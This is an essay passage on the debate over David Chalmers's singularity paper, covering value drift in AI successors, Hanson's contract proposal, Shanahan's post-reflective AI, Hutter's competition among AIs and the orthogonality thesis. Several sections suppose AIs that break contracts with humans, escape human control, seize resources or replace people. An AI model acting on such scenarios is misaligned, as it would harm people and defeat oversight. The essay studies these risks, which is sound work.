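Chalmers's reply is about competition and does not address value drift. A Nanny could keep its values perfectly and still fail because another AI overtook it. The same argument seems to count against his own cautious explosion, though he does not consider this. While careful developers study a system at level *n*, less careful ones could go on to level *n* + 1, as his own warning about competition suggests. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

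This problem affects the cautious explosion less in some ways. An aversion to creating successors may be much easier to build than a Nanny, and Chalmers claims only that it might improve the odds. But if only the most careful developers slow down, the first AI++ may come from a less careful one.

Chalmers considers an AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems. If it is the first AI+, he thinks an intelligence explosion may well be inevitable. If other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to control it. So a cautious explosion probably requires cautious systems to come first and restrain later ones, which is much the same job Goertzel would give the Nanny.

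## Hanson and Shanahan on whether values must, or can, be held fixed

Proof, delay and the AI Nanny are all ways of keeping an AI's original values in place. In the symposium, Hanson argues that this is unnecessary. He thinks the problem Chalmers describes is an old one between generations, and that law and money can handle it without guaranteeing what later systems will value.

### Hanson on changing values

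Hanson counts anything, biological or machine, that comes from people and echoes them as a descendant. Older generations usually want younger ones to stay loyal to their clans, religions, customs and moral norms. Younger generations change anyway, through random drift or because they adapt to new circumstances. He writes that most people who lived a few centuries ago would probably dislike many of the ways loyalties have changed since. He sees Chalmers's concern about the values of AI+ and AI++ as another case of this, and finds no reason in Chalmers's paper to treat it as special.

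Hanson had already made a similar case in a 2010 blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, which answers the passage where Chalmers expects disaster from any powerful AI with the wrong values. Hanson says that people might fear such an AI because it is a stranger, because it might outbid them for scarce goods, or because it might go to war with them or steal from them. He thinks only the fear of strangers has much to do with differing values, and that this fear is out of date because trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people with very different values. Shared values can even make competition worse, since someone who wants a sea view does better if the rich prefer mountains.

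In a note added to the post, Hanson says he does not mean that robots' values make no difference. He thinks that worrying about the overall difference distracts people from better ways to keep the peace, such as living among robots under the same institutions.

Hanson has kept to this view since. In an essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he writes that people are giving AIs traits such as love, laughter, art, law and liberty, and that AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. This is close to Chalmers's account of inheritance, but Hanson does not want anyone to enforce the inheritance. He argues that natural selection favours helping one's descendants, even those who differ greatly from oneself. That may explain why people have an instinct to help their descendants, but if someone cares more about particular values than about having descendants,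 it gives them little reason to accept losing those values.

In a more recent post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson expects AIs to change their priorities and to win conflicts with their human ancestors, as descendants generally have. He says preventing this would take unprecedented powers over descendants. So he accepts the factual part of Chalmers's objection, that the original values will probably not last, but denies that this is a special reason for alarm about AI.

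Hanson's own account of history suggests one way AI could be special. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, he observes that values have changed faster when capacities grew faster, so overlapping generations have had more to disagree about. Chalmers expects AI++ within decades of AI+. If values change as quickly as capacities do, people could see as much drift in one lifetime as earlier generations produced over thousands of years. Hanson has acknowledged that older minds could not be sure of a peaceful retirement in such a world.

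Chalmers complains about speed too, though he is discussing intelligence, not values. Hanson had said that existing trends, including rising IQ scores, would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that a rise of three points per decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best.

Hanson does worry about drift in human culture, which he thinks is becoming less adaptive because it has lost variety and faces weaker selection than it once did. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the problem, and he fears that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this. A reader of the post objected that the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

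### Contracts instead of fixed values

Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of two kinds of contract. Retirement contracts let people save while they are productive and draw on the savings when younger generations have overtaken them. Bequest contracts let an older generation pay later ones to keep particular loyalties after it has died. He says interest gives the dead enormous sums to pay with, although courts now enforce few such conditions because people dislike letting "dead hands" control the future. Awret classes the proposal as an external constraint. In his summary, the contracts would oblige an AI++ to upload people (transfer their minds to computers).

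Hanson thinks that making AI provably friendly would require strict controls on every future descendant of such an AI. He calls his own plan, which relies on contracts, far easier, safer and more workable, but concedes that it would not work in every scenario.

A contract can limit the harm from value drift because it governs conduct. An AI that no longer cares about people may still look after them if the payment is worth more than the trouble. Paying an heir to hold certain values is harder, since a court would have to tell whether the heir really holds them or only acts as if it does. Hanson allows that copying minds directly might keep the values of new generations closer to those of earlier ones, and that encoding values explicitly and transparently might make them easier to pass on. Both would also make contracts over values easier to enforce. But these are ways AI differs from earlier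 generations, and they support Chalmers's plan to build values in.

Chalmers gives two replies, both based on the great difference in power between AI+ systems and people. What people can offer an AI+ may not outweigh what it could gain by acting differently, and an AI+ may have little incentive to respect human law. In the 2010 paper he adds that the laws of a much more powerful AI might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. He says both points depend greatly on what the AI values. Even fairly similar values might not be enough, as encounters between indigenous and invading societies tend to show. He concludes that Hanson's plan still requires the values of AI systems to "fall within an appropriate range".

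Interest does not fully answer the worry about payment. If a human fund holds 1% of the world's wealth and grows as fast as the economy, it will become very large but will still be 1%. An AI+ that could take the fund would not need to earn it. The payment is therefore only as secure as the law that protects it, so the worry about law is more basic than the worry about payment.

Chalmers does not mention value drift in this reply, but his conclusion seems to raise the problem again. A range of acceptable values is easier to preserve than an exact set, but every generation still has to stay within it. Suppose that each generation shifts the values by one unit along a scale, in a random direction, and that the acceptable range extends 10 units either way. The values will take 100 generations, on average, to reach the edge, but only 10 if every shift is in the same direction.

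Hanson's best answer is that descendants will hesitate to break long-established contract law, because a breach could weaken that law more widely and threaten the social order built on it. An AI would then keep its contracts with people because it needs its contracts with other AIs. This reason does not depend on affection for humans, so it could still hold after the AI's values had drifted a great deal.

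But it does depend on the AIs' circumstances. A single dominant AI++ would have no partners to lose. If there are many AIs, they might be able to break their contracts with people and keep those with one another, much as European settlers broke treaties with indigenous peoples while their own courts went on enforcing contracts. Hanson's advice to put humans and robots under the same institutions should make it harder to treat the two kinds of contract differently. AIs might also stop needing the institutions if, like FairBot, they can cooperate by reading each other's code. People have no code to read, so they couldn't cooperate with AIs in this way. Hanson's answer is therefore most convincing for early AI+ systems that still share an economy with people, and becomes less convincing as AIs approach AI++.

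### Would greater intelligence change values?

Hanson attributes changes in values to drift and adaptation. Chalmers considers that a system might also change its values because, as it becomes more intelligent, it sees that the ones it inherited are mistaken. He contrasts a view he takes from David Hume, that a system can have any values however intelligent and rational it is, with one he takes from Immanuel Kant, that some values are more rational than others.

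If the Kantian view is correct and rationality increases with intelligence, then intelligence will constrain values. A sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Chalmers says this would make later systems harder to constrain, but might also give them better values. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and AI++ would presumably be benign.

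The goal-preservation argument does not rule out this kind of change, because a Kantian system would also judge its goals. The system would make the change deliberately and on reflection, rather than through an accident or an override. Designers could avoid it only by starting with values that reason supports.

Chalmers has several reservations about the hopeful version. A system may be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have had in mind a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not increase with intelligence. And even if intelligence does affect values, it may not make them more moral. Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers says there is a case that replacing humans with nonhuman systems would be objectively good, though bad from a human point of view. A perfectly moral AI++ might accept that case. Early in the process, an AI+ could also be intelligent enough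 to reject its old values before it is intelligent enough to find better ones.

Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Discussions of AI usually assume a design in which goals are separate from reasoning about facts and how to achieve the goals. He accepts that such designs are possible, at least in limited systems, but doubts that every AI will have one, that people have one, or that it is an effective route to AI.

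Awret finds Kantian elements in two of the symposium articles. One is Schmidhuber's, because Gödel machines can rewrite their own value functions. Calling this Kantian seems doubtful, since the machines evaluate every rewrite by their current utility function, as a Humean system would.

The physicist Frank Tipler goes further than Kant. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), he argues that the laws of physics guarantee a singularity and that science and rationality contain an ethical system. This system, he says, will stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". According to Awret, Tipler reasons that AI+ must be honest to produce good science. But a system could report its results honestly and still be neutral about human existence, so the argument needs a further step from honesty to protecting people. Chalmers replies only to the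 physics in Tipler's argument.

### Shanahan's post-reflective AI

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Shanahan rejects the usual picture in which a benevolent AI has benevolent successors and a psychopathic AI has psychopathic ones. He thinks both kinds of AI are stereotypes drawn from modern Western values. His alternative is an AI+ that thinks about itself in a way people almost never achieve.

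Shanahan starts from the ability to distinguish how things seem from how they are. A creature with this ability can investigate the world, but it can also wonder whether everything it perceives is an illusion. Descartes pursued this doubt until he was certain only of his own thinking self. Shanahan holds that people who follow Descartes end up with a self cut off from the world, and with questions about consciousness and personal survival that they cannot settle. A "post-reflective" mind has faced these questions and given up the conception of the self that leads to them. It can still tell itself from others for practical purposes, but it no longer cares whether it survives.

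Very few people, if any, have reached this condition, because evolution built concern for a single, lasting self into the human mind, but an AI need not have that history. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that regularly split and merge, each passing on its memories. They would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, and might conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think", as Descartes did. Splitting and merging should be much easier for software than for biological creatures.

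Shanahan expects the motives of a post-reflective AI+ to be unfamiliar, and he sees no reason to think it would want to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI+ were post-reflective and none produced successors, the intelligence explosion would stop before AI++. The post-reflective condition would then be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters.

This would end the chain of self-improvement through which values might drift, but it would not save Chalmers's plan, because the AI+ would already have motives that its designers did not choose. Losing the idea of a self also might not remove the wish for self-improvement. Omohundro's book-loving agent could want to become more capable for the sake of the books, without caring whether it survives. People could also improve an AI+ that had no wish to improve itself.

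Shanahan suggests that creative intelligence may require a particular kind of mind, so that the only path to a mind superior to ours passes through the post-reflective condition. He says he is not making a prediction. He allows that systems might reach AI++ before they become post-reflective, and that powerful and destructive AIs might never become post-reflective.

Chalmers notes that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan likes best. By the same reasoning, Chalmers jokes, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists" like him, who think consciousness is something over and above physical processes. He seriously thinks that systems so much more intelligent than people will have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated, and he hopes they might make progress on the problem of consciousness.

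Chalmers does not connect this with the values of AI++, but it seems to support his objection. If nobody can anticipate the insights, designers cannot be sure that the values they choose will survive them. This is clearest on a Kantian view, where an insight could show that a value is irrational. A value could also fail to survive on a Humean view, because an insight might change the concepts a system uses to state its goals. For example, an AI++ told to protect human survival might conclude, as Shanahan's post-reflective mind does, that there is no fact about whether a person survives being copied. It might then see no loss in replacing people with copies, though many people would.

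### Competition among later systems

Values could also change across a population of AIs even if no single system changed its own. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), expects people to try out many goals in the first systems but eventually to lose control as AIs build more AIs. He expects the systems to compete for limited computing resources. Those that aim to acquire resources will tend to get more of them and spread, and before long most of the population will have that goal, whatever the designers wanted.

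Suppose resource-seekers start as 1% of the population and double in number each generation, while the other systems grow in number by half. The resource-seekers will make up half the population after 16 generations and 99% after 32. Every system passes on its values perfectly, so neither goal preservation nor a proof about one lineage would prevent this outcome.

Hutter also expects changed circumstances to alter values, even in a virtual society that begins with uploaded humans. Copying would make individual lives easy to replace, and he thinks people value life partly because it is hard to replace. The value placed on a single life could therefore fall long before AI++. Chalmers calls Hutter's discussion of these social consequences "well-taken" but does not relate it to his own plan.

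Hutter limits his prediction to societies of free agents. A single AI, or a society under tight central control, could develop quite differently. Among free agents, he expects hostility to be limited only where it brings no advantage, as when economic competition replaces war. This gives some support to Hanson's contracts between AIs that can harm one another, but less to contracts between AIs and people who can no longer harm them.

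### Later debate on intelligence and goals

In 2012 Nick Bostrom, who wrote one of the symposium articles with Shulman, gave the Humean side its best-known later form, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis could be true even if Kant was right about reason in a fuller sense. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones an intelligence explosion would produce. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) treats some change in values as desirable, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to philosophically reflective AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. But tests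 done before the handover could not show directly where later reflection would lead.
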